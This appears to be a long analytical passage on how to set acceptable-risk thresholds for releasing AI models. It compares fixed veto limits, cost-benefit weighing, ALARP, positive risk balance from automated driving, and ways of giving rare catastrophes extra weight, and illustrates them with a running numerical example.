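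The *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary, and NIST is revising it. Version 1.0 advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so two companies could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

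The companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. They may base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. The promises are public, but the text provides no penalty for breaking them.

None of the four texts gives a number for an acceptable risk of harm. A provider or regulator has to find it elsewhere.

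### Where the limits come from

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk, one of which is to look at the risks people already accept. Some regulators have used ordinary activities such as driving as a guide. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas the victims of an engineered pandemic would not have chosen the risk. Caputo and colleagues mention surveys of the people affected as another starting point.

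The second way is to copy limits from another industry or country, as most regulators appear to have done. This may explain why many of them set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. Some have compared whole industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, looked at the risks of coal because it was the competing way to generate electricity.

Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly frequency they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference, according to a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues that Koessler and colleagues cite. In the survey, Britain treats one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable for transporting dangerous substances. Switzerland treats one in a billion as unacceptable and one in 100 billion as acceptable for fixed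 installations and tunnels.

A company that wants to borrow a limit can therefore choose among very different ones. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 1,000 people would be far above the Swiss limits but between the two British ones. Limits can also differ within a single industry. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the United States requires the risk of reactor failure to stay below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, while France uses one in 100,000.

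The third way is cost–benefit analysis, which few regulators appear to have done systematically. Maritime regulators are an exception. They worked out how much benefit to society should correspond to the risk of one death, using aviation as the model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated the benefits from company revenues and then applied the ratio to shipping.

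Koessler and colleagues think cost–benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure of those benefits, since a scientific discovery made with a model may earn its developer very little. Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical, warning that cost–benefit analysis is poorly suited to uncertain, safety-critical decisions and to harms that nobody can quantify.

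Whichever method they use, regulators also have to decide what the limit covers. A one-year period would fit a company's business cycle, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the resulting attack might fall outside the assessment. The American limit on nuclear risk to groups considers people within 50 miles of a power plant, but a chatbot can contribute to harm anywhere. A company could also meet an apparently strict limit by counting fewer kinds of harm.

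### Two limits and the space between them

Many industries combine a veto with weighing through the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Risks above an upper limit are vetoed whatever the benefits. In the middle zone below that limit, the operator can refuse a further safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

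ALARP differs from ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Suppose the cyberattack in the four-risk example falls in the range where ALARP applies, with an expected loss of $100 million a year, and a new safeguard would halve its probability, saving an expected $50 million a year. If the safeguard costs $80 million, the company would reject it under a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to pay for it, because $80 million isn't grossly more than $50 million. It could refuse if the safeguard cost $5 billion.

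According to Behrens and Özcan, British nuclear operators apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle by submitting a safety case, a documented argument that covers all potential hazards and shows why reducing the risks further would be disproportionately expensive. The regulator judges each facility individually, which allows for local differences. But critics call ALARP vague and say it can encourage excessive caution and hold back innovation.

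Teichmann interprets the AI Act in the same terms, with banned uses in the top zone and high-risk systems in the middle. The comparison is useful, but Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and doesn't mention grossly disproportionate cost. A provider that cites ALARP to refuse an expensive safeguard would be relying on an interpretation of the Act.

### Deciding before the results are in

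A rule that weighs risks against benefits makes it easier to excuse a risk after it has been estimated. If the biology team reports a 1-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic just before a launch, people who want to release the model can raise the estimated benefits, change a weight or lower any of the risk estimates. A fixed limit leaves them fewer ways to justify the release.

Letting one unacceptable risk block a system also puts more pressure on the estimate of that risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low figures. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Companies could also divide a risk into steps and have different people assess each step. For a biological attack, the steps might be forming the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

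Dividing the estimate among several assessors only helps if they are independent. Suppose five people each estimate the probability of one step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded, and the company multiplies the results to get 1 in 100,000. If each had given a figure 37% lower, the final estimate would have been ten times smaller and just within the limit of 1 in a million, without anyone having to say anything obviously false.

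Veto decisions are also easier for outsiders to check. An inspector needs the limit, the risk estimate and the evidence behind that estimate. To check a weighing decision, the inspector would also need every weight and an estimate of the benefits. Caputo and colleagues similarly argue that risk tiers show the public how much risk it is accepting and how companies manage it.

The Code of Practice gives the EU's AI Office much of the material for such a check. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the office a report that justifies its finding of acceptable risk, describes the safety margins and explains how it made the decision. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.

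This is still weaker than practice in established industries. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation sectors, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies have to demonstrate safety, and inspectors return repeatedly. Under the Code, the company defines its own tiers. An inspector can check whether the company kept to them, but the company can easily do so if it set lenient ones.

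The main objection to the veto rule is that setting the limit already involves weighing harms against benefits. A regulator that chooses one in a million because a stricter limit would deprive society of too much benefit has made that comparison without knowing what a particular model would be worth. A limit designed for chatbots that bring $2 billion of benefits a year would equally block a medical model that brings $200 billion.

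Legal scholars raised a similar objection to the original AI Act proposal, which required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. The article *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the proposal's approach unworkable and supported amendments that would bring reasonableness, costs and benefits into the judgement.

Defenders of the veto rule can accept that choosing a limit this way involves weighing, but they reply that setting it in advance changes who does the weighing and what they stand to gain. A teacher who sets the pass mark before an exam may choose it badly, but can't adjust it to help a favourite student who scored 48. Similarly, a regulator or board that sets a limit a year ahead isn't under pressure to rescue a particular launch. However, the limit will sometimes be wrong for the model in question.

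This reply holds only if the limit is hard to change. Under the Code, a company that changes its framework must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. But the company has up to four weeks after notifying the Commission about a model to confirm the framework, as long as it does so at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then it may already know most of its test results, and it could change the limit to suit them, although the record would show the change.

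The case for a strict numerical veto is weaker still when the estimates are unreliable. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 may be wrong by far more than the factor of ten that separates it from the limit. Having many separate limits also makes a false alarm more likely. Koessler and colleagues suggest less rigid responses to an estimate that crosses the limit, such as running more thorough tests or notifying the board or a regulator, who could be given the power to stop the release.

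### Blocked until mitigated

A veto is usually temporary. The Seoul commitments concern risks that remain intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and NIST's advice to stop applies until the organisation can manage the risks. A signatory of the European Code that finds a risk unacceptable has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, starting with identifying the risks. Safeguards might include filtering the training data, monitoring users' requests, training the model to refuse some of them, or giving access only to vetted users.

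In the four-risk example, suppose the company offers the model's advanced biology functions only to approved laboratories. This lowers the chance of a pandemic to 1 in 10 million, which meets the limit with the tenfold safety margin, and reduces the benefits by $50 million a year. The expected pandemic loss falls from $100 million to $1 million a year, so subtracting expected losses from benefits also favours this version, by $49 million a year. If the restriction instead reduced the benefits by $500 million a year, the two rules would again give different results. The veto rule would still require the restriction, but the subtraction would favour the original model.

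If the restriction takes three months to build, the delay also costs the company and its users about $375 million in net benefits. At $49 million a year, recovering that would take more than seven years. A supporter of the veto rule has to defend the delay on other grounds, such as the unfairness of exposing people to a risk they never agreed to, or the possibility that a pandemic is much more likely than estimated.

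Some vetoes are permanent because no available safeguard is good enough. Caputo and colleagues conclude that the company shouldn't deploy the system in that case. The AI Act also bans certain uses outright, including social scoring, and a provider can't make a banned use lawful by improving the system's accuracy. These bans come closest to answering Kaminski's complaint, because lawmakers did ask whether anyone should use the technology at all.

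## The case for weighing risks against each other and against benefits

Supporters of a weighing rule start from the fact that no release is free of risk. Almost any useful model will harm somebody, and keeping it off the market harms the people it would have helped. They therefore ask whether a release does more good than harm. If B is the benefit, and p and L are the probability and size of each loss, the rule is:

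Release if B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

In the four-risk example, this rule releases the model that the veto rule blocked, because the benefits of $2 billion exceed the expected losses of $500 million.

### What a refusal costs

Refusing a release can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Suppose a medical chatbot gives advice that kills ten people a year but also detects illnesses early enough to save 200 others. Blocking it prevents the ten deaths but also stops the chatbot from saving the 200, so 190 more people die each year. The ten victims of a released chatbot can be identified and their families can complain, whereas nobody knows whose illnesses a blocked chatbot would have detected. Supporters of weighing argue that whether the victims can be identified shouldn't affect the decision.

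In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino point out that the AI systems with the greatest social value may also pose the highest risks, because people use them where the stakes are high, as in medical triage. A rule that ignores benefits is likely to block such systems more often than trivial ones.

A veto can also favour the more harmful of two systems. Suppose a company allows at most $120 million a year in expected losses from any one risk. Model A has expected losses of $110 million from each of four risks, or $440 million in total. Model B has expected losses of $130 million from fraud and $20 million from each of the other three, or $190 million in total. The veto rule allows A and blocks B, although B does less than half as much harm. The veto does little damage if the company can quickly reduce B's fraud losses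 by $10 million, but the objection is stronger if it can't.

### The highest acceptable probability

For a single risk, the weighing rule says to release if B is greater than p × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the limit on the probability:

p < B ÷ L

The highest acceptable probability of a harm is the benefit, minus the expected losses from any other risks, divided by the loss that harm would cause. In the four-risk example, fraud, medical advice and the cyberattack have a combined expected loss of $400 million, which leaves $1.6 billion of the benefit. Dividing this by the pandemic's $10 trillion loss gives 0.00016, or 1 in 6,250 a year. The estimated chance of a pandemic is 1 in 100,000, well below that limit.

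Unlike the limit in a veto rule, this one depends on how useful the model is:

| Yearly benefit | Highest acceptable chance of a pandemic | Decision if the chance is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $450 million | 1 in 200,000 | Refuse |
| $2 billion | 1 in 6,250 | Release |
| $200 billion | About 1 in 50 | Release |

The first row shows that a weighing rule can rule out a release, because the expected losses of $500 million exceed the benefit. The last row shows why many people distrust the rule. A 1 in 50 chance of a pandemic each year adds up to about 18% over ten years, and few people would knowingly accept that risk in return for a very good chatbot. Anyone who rejects this result but wants to keep the rule has to argue that a pandemic is worse than a $10 trillion loss, or that large losses should count for more than their expected value.

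The limits for different risks also depend on each other. The same calculation for the cyberattack gives a maximum acceptable chance of 16% a year. But a cyber risk that high would use up the whole surplus, so any increase in the pandemic risk would make the release a net loss.

### Benefits and risks in medical device law

European medical device law has for years required a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the manufacturer must make a "benefit–risk determination" that combines all the assessments of benefit and risk relevant to the device's intended use. A heart valve that carries a real risk of death during surgery can be acceptable if patients would probably die sooner without it, but the same risk would be unacceptable in a device that removes wrinkles.

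The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but defines this as reducing them without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite an example from ISO guidance of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power below the effective level would make it less dangerous but useless to the surgeon, so the manufacturer doesn't have to do it. Even if the manufacturer has taken every possible precaution, a device fails if its remaining risks are too high relative to its benefits.

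Risks and benefits are easier to weigh for medical devices than for general-purpose AI. The patient who bears a device's risk usually receives its benefit and can refuse the treatment, unlike the victims of an engineered pandemic. A device also has an intended purpose, so its manufacturer knows which benefits to count.

The law is less clear about how much money a manufacturer has to spend on safety. In 2010, the European Commission objected to the standard for medical device risks, ISO 14971, because it let manufacturers consider costs. The later European version did not allow this. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the organisations that certify devices then said they were unsure when manufacturers could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

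### How the AI Act dealt with reasonableness

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act copied the phrase "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out the definition that refers to benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the result unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard, so without some idea of reasonable effort it can't know when it has done enough. They expected providers to fall back on the "state of the art", which might just mean whatever the large technology companies were doing. They did not object in principle to the separate requirement that each residual risk be acceptable.

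They recommended borrowing the idea of reasonableness from the law of negligence. Courts in common-law countries consider four things when they decide whether someone took enough care:

- how likely the harm was
- how severe it would be
- what a precaution would have cost
- how much the precaution would have reduced the usefulness of the activity

Speed limits illustrate the case for weighing risks against benefits. A limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths but make cars almost useless.

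Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge the strong objection that their proposal would let a company's engineers make value judgements about other people's rights, while the company profits from lenient ones. They respond that the law should give risk reduction more weight than cost, as ALARP does, and resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They also want regulators and the people affected to take part in deciding what is acceptable.

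The final Act, adopted in 2024, included some of the changes they wanted. It replaced "as far as possible" with as far as "technically feasible" and called for "appropriate and targeted" measures. But it left out the European Parliament's wording that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, and its proposal to weigh safety measures against a system's potential benefits. The Act limits how much effort a provider must make, but Article 9(5) doesn't explicitly allow large benefits to justify a large risk. A provider could still consider benefits when deciding what "acceptable" means, because the Act doesn't define the word.

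### At least as safe as the existing system

A company can avoid putting a price on benefits by comparing a new system with the one it would replace. The principle "globally at least equivalent" comes from French railway safety. It requires the total risk of a new system to be no higher than that of a comparable existing one:

R(new) ≤ R(existing)

A new metro line can be acceptable even if it has more platform accidents than the old one, as long as it has enough fewer collisions to compensate. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving automation, lists several such grounds for accepting a risk, including comparison with established systems, reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and a "positive risk balance".

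The comparison requires a suitable existing system as a baseline. For automated driving, the obvious baseline is the human driver. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers have no common baseline, although some of their policies contain clauses about marginal risk.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this comparison a condition for licensing in 2017. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote its rule that licensing isn't justifiable unless the technology promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and if a system achieves it, risks that engineers can't remove may be acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for automated vehicles also take human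 driving as their baseline.

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars replaced all human drivers and were only 10% safer, they would save about 4,000 lives a year, so each year of delay would mean about 4,000 preventable deaths. In a 2017 report that Koopman and Widen discuss, Kalra and Groves argued for releasing the technology at about that level of safety. The public may want safer cars than that. In a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, people found a system four or five times as safe as a human driver tolerable, but broad acceptance required one a hundred times as safe.

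A positive risk balance is also difficult to prove. Koopman and Widen put the American average at about one death per 74 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 220 million miles before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than that average. The average may not be a fair comparison either, since it includes drunk drivers, old cars and icy country roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

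The choice of baseline can even hide the fact that a computer drives worse than a person. Suppose automatic emergency braking reduces deaths by 20%, and letting the computer drive then increases them by 12%. The automated car causes about 10% fewer deaths than the average car without emergency braking, so it has a positive risk balance. But it would be safer still if a person drove it. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the benefit of the braking system offsets the harm from the computer's mistakes.

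### A lower average with more pedestrian deaths

Philip Koopman's main objection to positive risk balance is that a lower total can hide a shift of harm from one group to another. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a technology that halves road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. For example, suppose 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year in a city, and with automated cars 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians would die. The total falls from 100 to 50, but pedestrians face twice the risk, perhaps so that other people can ride more safely.

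In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman proposes a set of separate conditions instead of a single total. One of them, a positive risk balance, is a weighing test. The others include no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, no unjustified breaking of traffic rules and no unresolved defects of the kind that would lead to a recall. A car that fails any condition is unacceptable, however well it does on the rest. A 2020 report for the European Commission similarly recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if total harm falls.

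A supporter of weighing could give pedestrians' deaths extra weight. In the city example, the cars save 70 occupants and kill 20 more pedestrians, so each pedestrian's death would have to count more than 3.5 times as much as an occupant's for the weighing to rule out release. Koopman rejects this remedy because any set of weights lets safety gains for one group make up for losses to another. The disagreement is therefore about whether such trades are ever legitimate.

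Under Koopman's rule, for every year the city waits for a version that is as safe for pedestrians, 50 more people die than if it had allowed the cars. He also argues largely from what the public will accept. He may be right that people would reject a technology that killed more pedestrians, but a public backlash wouldn't show that refusing to save the 50 lives was right. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) makes a better argument, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It separates the people exposed to a risk from those who benefit and those who decide, and asks whether the exposed people share in the benefit or had any say in the decision.

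The most extreme cases in this debate are invented, and the real incidents that Koopman and Widen collected are less clear. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a poor district. The risk may be concentrated there, but the district also has some of the city's heaviest emergency traffic, and nobody definitively showed that the interference had injured anyone.

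Car safety standards include both separate and combined assessments of risk. Under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, manufacturers tend to check hazards one at a time and consider the car safe if none poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes that developers of automated vehicles set risk limits for both the vehicle as a whole and particular scenarios.

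### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has published the criteria it uses to approve new software, vehicles and service areas. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve of them. They include something close to a positive risk balance, since the company compares predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. In simulated conflicts caused by other road users, it also compares its system with a reference driver, such as a model of someone sober and attentive.

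Waymo examines risks to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists separately, so good results for passengers don't automatically hide bad ones for people outside the car. It also has criteria for traffic rules, cybersecurity, rare but severe crashes, and vehicles that stop where they shouldn't. Some criteria measure performance, and others check whether engineers have completed a process, such as resolving all the relevant software bugs.

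The company doesn't combine the twelve results with a formula. Favarò and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, say a fully quantitative total isn't currently achievable for such different sources of harm. Instead, the decision passes through three levels:

1. Specialists responsible for each method report their results and compare them with targets set before the evaluation.
2. A committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
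3. A Safety Board makes the final decision.

Waymo weighs most results against each other when deciding whether to deploy. No criterion has formal priority, and failing one seldom settles the decision. However, a single event can still block an entire deployment, as has happened in the past.

The board also decides how to release the system. It can limit the total mileage, introduce the software in stages or assign fewer miles to cities where the company is less certain of its performance. This reduces the damage if a prediction is wrong. Suppose Waymo expects one serious injury per five million miles and allows ten million miles. It then expects two serious injuries. If the true rate is three times higher, there will be about six before anyone has to decide whether to continue. An AI company can similarly limit its exposure by restricting the number of users.

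Waymo tries to meet the commission's standard and answer Koopman's objection, but outsiders can't tell whether it succeeds. Waymo hasn't published all its numerical targets, so they don't know how much added risk to pedestrians the board would accept in return for fewer deaths overall. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company uses data from the road to check its predictions after a release. However, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, note that public crash reports lack figures needed to calculate a crash rate, such as miles driven.

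### Economic models of when to release AI

Economists have applied the same comparison to AI as a whole. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a technology that raises everyone's consumption by a rate g each year but carries a yearly chance δ of human extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if

δ < g ÷ v

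The highest acceptable risk of extinction is the benefit of AI divided by the loss from extinction. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that limit is about 1.7% a year. At a risk of 1%, society would therefore use AI, at least for a while. As people grow richer, they care more about surviving and less about further consumption, so the value of a year of life rises. Once it reaches ten years of consumption, the limit falls to 1% and society should stop using AI.

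The stopping point depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society stops after four and a half years, becomes 57% richer and accepts about a 4% chance of extinction. Jones also found that people would accept much larger risks if AI lengthened their lives, because they would then be risking years of life to gain years of life.

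The model is useful for showing which assumptions matter, but not for deciding how much risk to accept. It treats the chance of extinction as known and assumes that society can stop using AI whenever it wants and keep the gains.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models the adoption of a new technology when people are unsure how risky it is. The technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive, but it may also cause a disaster, after which some sectors may be unable to return to the old technology. People learn more about the danger over time. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose by moving before the danger is clear.

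Waiting can therefore be better than releasing even when the expected benefits exceed the expected losses. Suppose the 1-in-100,000 pandemic estimate in the four-risk example reflects a 99% chance that the model can't cause a pandemic and a 1% chance that it causes one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. In the dangerous case, the expected pandemic loss is $10 billion and releasing the model costs society a net $8.4 billion a year. A three-month study that revealed whether the model is dangerous would avoid this loss in one case out of 100, which is worth $84 million for each year the model would be in use. The delay costs $375 million, so the study is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay in use for more than about four and a half years.

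Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they don't bear all the damage it may cause. Suppose the company in the four-risk example expects a profit of $400 million a year from its model and can lose at most its own value of $50 billion in a disaster. If it counts only its own profits and losses, it will accept up to a 1 in 125 chance of a pandemic each year, 50 times the limit for society as a whole. Regulation can narrow that gap, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's model a single rule for all sectors generally doesn't produce the best outcome.

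## The case for giving rare catastrophes extra weight

In the four-risk example, the bad medical advice and the pandemic have the same expected loss of $100 million a year. The reason for treating them alike is that their average losses would be about equal in the long run. Over 100,000 years, the bad advice would cost $10 trillion, and the pandemic would happen about once and also cost $10 trillion.

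Over ten years, the bad advice would cost $1 billion. The pandemic would almost certainly cost nothing, but there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is the same, but a company would have to sell the model for about 100,000 years to expect one pandemic, and no company will. Many people would pay more to remove the pandemic risk than to stop the bad advice, and supporters of giving catastrophes extra weight think those people are right.

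Some reasons for giving rare catastrophes extra weight concern the size of the loss. A pandemic that fills every hospital also kills people who have heart attacks that week, and a country recovers more slowly if its power, courts and food supply fail together. If such effects bring the pandemic's true cost to $30 trillion, its expected loss is $300 million, and the ordinary calculation already gives it more weight than the bad advice. The more controversial claim is that a disaster deserves extra weight even after someone has counted all its consequences correctly.

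### Limits that fall faster than deaths rise

Safety regulators have long used F–N curves, which show how often accidents kill N or more people, to give large accidents extra weight. If a system has 0.1 accidents a year that kill ten people and 0.01 a year that kill 100, its curve is at 0.11 for ten deaths, because both types kill at least ten people, and at 0.01 for 100 deaths.

Regulators compare the curve with a limit line. In TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, the general formula is

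F(n) ≤ C / nᵃ

Here F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people, C is the limit for one or more deaths, and a determines how steeply the limit falls. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which the textbook calls risk neutral. If a is 2, it must be 100 times rarer. The Netherlands uses a steepness of 2 and a C of 1 in 1,000 for industrial sites such as chemical plants:

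| Deaths | Yearly limit if a = 1 | Yearly limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

The last row extends the lines far beyond any possible accident at a chemical plant. A model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people would exceed the neutral limit by a factor of 10,000 and the steep one by a factor of ten billion. Authorities may still accept a site above the Dutch line, but they must give reasons for accepting any site, including one below it.

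A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a different rule for the country as a whole. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely outcomes vary, to the expected number of deaths:

expected deaths + k × standard deviation ≤ limit

The committee proposed a k of 3. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. If the 100 people die together, the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the small accident and 1 for the large one, so the rule gives them scores of about 0.31 and 3.01. TU Delft gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 for both, but its formula treats the 100 deaths as independent, which removes most of the difference the rule is supposed to capture.

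### An inconsistency in F–N limits

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that F–N limits can give unreasonable results and are inconsistent. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the proof.

The proof uses a score v, the largest ratio between a system's actual frequency and the frequency allowed at any number of deaths. A system is tolerable if v is at most 1. Let the limit be 1/n:

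- System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year that kill ten people, so v = 0.1 × 10 = 1.
- System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 people, so v = 0.01 × 100 = 1.

Both systems are just tolerable. If a regulator treats them as one system and adds their limits, the combination should be just tolerable too. But the combined limit is 2/n, and the largest ratio occurs at ten deaths, where v = 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55. The combination appears to reach only about half its limit, although neither system has become safer.

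If both systems had 50% more accidents, each would fail with a score of 1.5, but the two together would pass with 0.825. An AI developer could exploit this by combining a biology tool and a cyber tool that had each failed and submitting them as one product. If the regulator instead kept the limit at 1/n for the combination, the original pair would score 1.1 and fail, although each had passed separately.

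The problem arises because the test uses only the point where the curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it most. Suppose one plant has 0.011 accidents a year, each of which kills 100 people. It fails with a score of 1.1 and causes 1.1 deaths a year on average. Another plant stays 10% below the limit at one, ten and 100 deaths. It passes but causes about 2.5 deaths a year on average.

Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility. An analyst scores how bad each possible accident would be, multiplies the score by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. The total for two systems together is then always the sum of their separate totals. An accident that kills 100 people can still count as more than 100 times as bad as one that kills one person, so the proof is an objection to F–N limits but not to giving catastrophes extra weight. It is also a weaker objection where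 the F–N limit is only a first check, as in the Netherlands, than where the limit settles the decision.

### Raising losses to a power

A simple way to make badness rise faster than the loss is to raise each loss to a power b greater than 1 before multiplying it by its probability:

D = p₁L₁ᵇ + p₂L₂ᵇ + … + pₙLₙᵇ

With b = 1.2, a loss ten times as large counts about 16 times as much. In the four-risk example, the pandemic then counts ten times as much as the bad medical advice, although their expected losses are equal, and its share of the total rises from 20% to about 63%. To compare D with the benefits, the company can work out which single certain loss the formula would treat as equally bad:

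| Power | Pandemic's share of the total | Equivalent certain loss | Decision if benefits are $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $0.5 billion | Release |
| 1.2 | 63% | $1.0 billion | Release |
| 1.5 | 96% | $4.8 billion | Refuse |
| 2 | 99.9% | $32 billion | Refuse |

The decision changes at a power of about 1.33, so two committee members who both want to give catastrophes "some" extra weight can still disagree about the release. No measurement of the model will resolve that disagreement.

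This method fits within expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Under that theory, people multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, and utility doesn't have to be proportional to money or lives.

However, the result depends on what counts as one loss, so the company also needs a rule for deciding that. The $200 million of fraud might consist of 200,000 thefts of $1,000 each. If the company applies the power of 1.2 to each theft separately, fraud counts for about one-eleventh as much as it does when the company treats the year's fraud as a single loss.

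### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk for the worst 0.1% of outcomes is the average loss across those outcomes. In 100,000 possible years under the four-risk model, the worst 0.1% are 100 years. One of them has a pandemic, which costs $10 trillion, and the other 99 each have a cyberattack, which costs $10 billion. The average loss is about $110 billion.

Without the pandemic, all 100 of the worst years would have a cyberattack, and their average loss would be about $10 billion. Removing the pandemic therefore lowers this measure by more than 90%, but lowers expected loss by only a fifth. Value at risk, the older measure that banks use, is the smallest loss among the worst years. Here it would be about $10 billion with or without the pandemic, because it doesn't depend on how much larger the other losses are.

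The company has to choose what share of years, counting from the worst, to average. For the worst 1% of years, the average is about $20 billion with the pandemic and $10 billion without it. For the worst 10%, the averages are $2.3 billion and $1.3 billion. A smaller share gives the pandemic more influence, much as a higher power does.

The measure also barely changes with ordinary harm. If fraud tripled to $600 million a year, the average for the worst 0.1% would rise by less than half a percent. A company that used only this measure could let fraud grow almost without limit, so it makes more sense to use it to cap disaster risk and to calculate expected loss separately.

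### Weights that depend on the ranking of outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak puts caution into the probabilities instead of the losses. Under her risk-weighted expected utility, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, set out as the best-defended alternative to the standard account of risk aversion, a person ranks the outcomes and applies a function r to the probability of doing at least that well. The weight of an outcome x is

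r(probability of x or better) − r(probability of better than x)

If r(p) = p, the weight is the probability of x. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². The weight on avoiding a pandemic then shrinks from 1 − p to (1 − p)², so the pandemic's weight grows from p to about 2p. The cyberattack also counts about double, so the total loss in the example rises from $500 million to about $700 million. A far more cautious person with r(p) = p¹⁰ would put the loss at about $2.3 billion and refuse the release.

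In both calculations, the weights of the pandemic and the cyberattack rise by nearly the same factor, although the pandemic's loss is 1,000 times larger. Buchak's rule better suits someone who dislikes unlucky outcomes in general than someone who thinks a global disaster belongs in a separate category from other losses.

Zhao argues against such caution in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Each decision is part of a longer series, over which nearly everyone would prefer a policy of always choosing the highest expected value. This argument gives a company good reason to be relaxed about fraud losses, which average out over many products, but it is weaker for pandemics. Across 1,000 separate model-years at the example's risk, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 1%, and a pandemic could end the series before anything averaged out.

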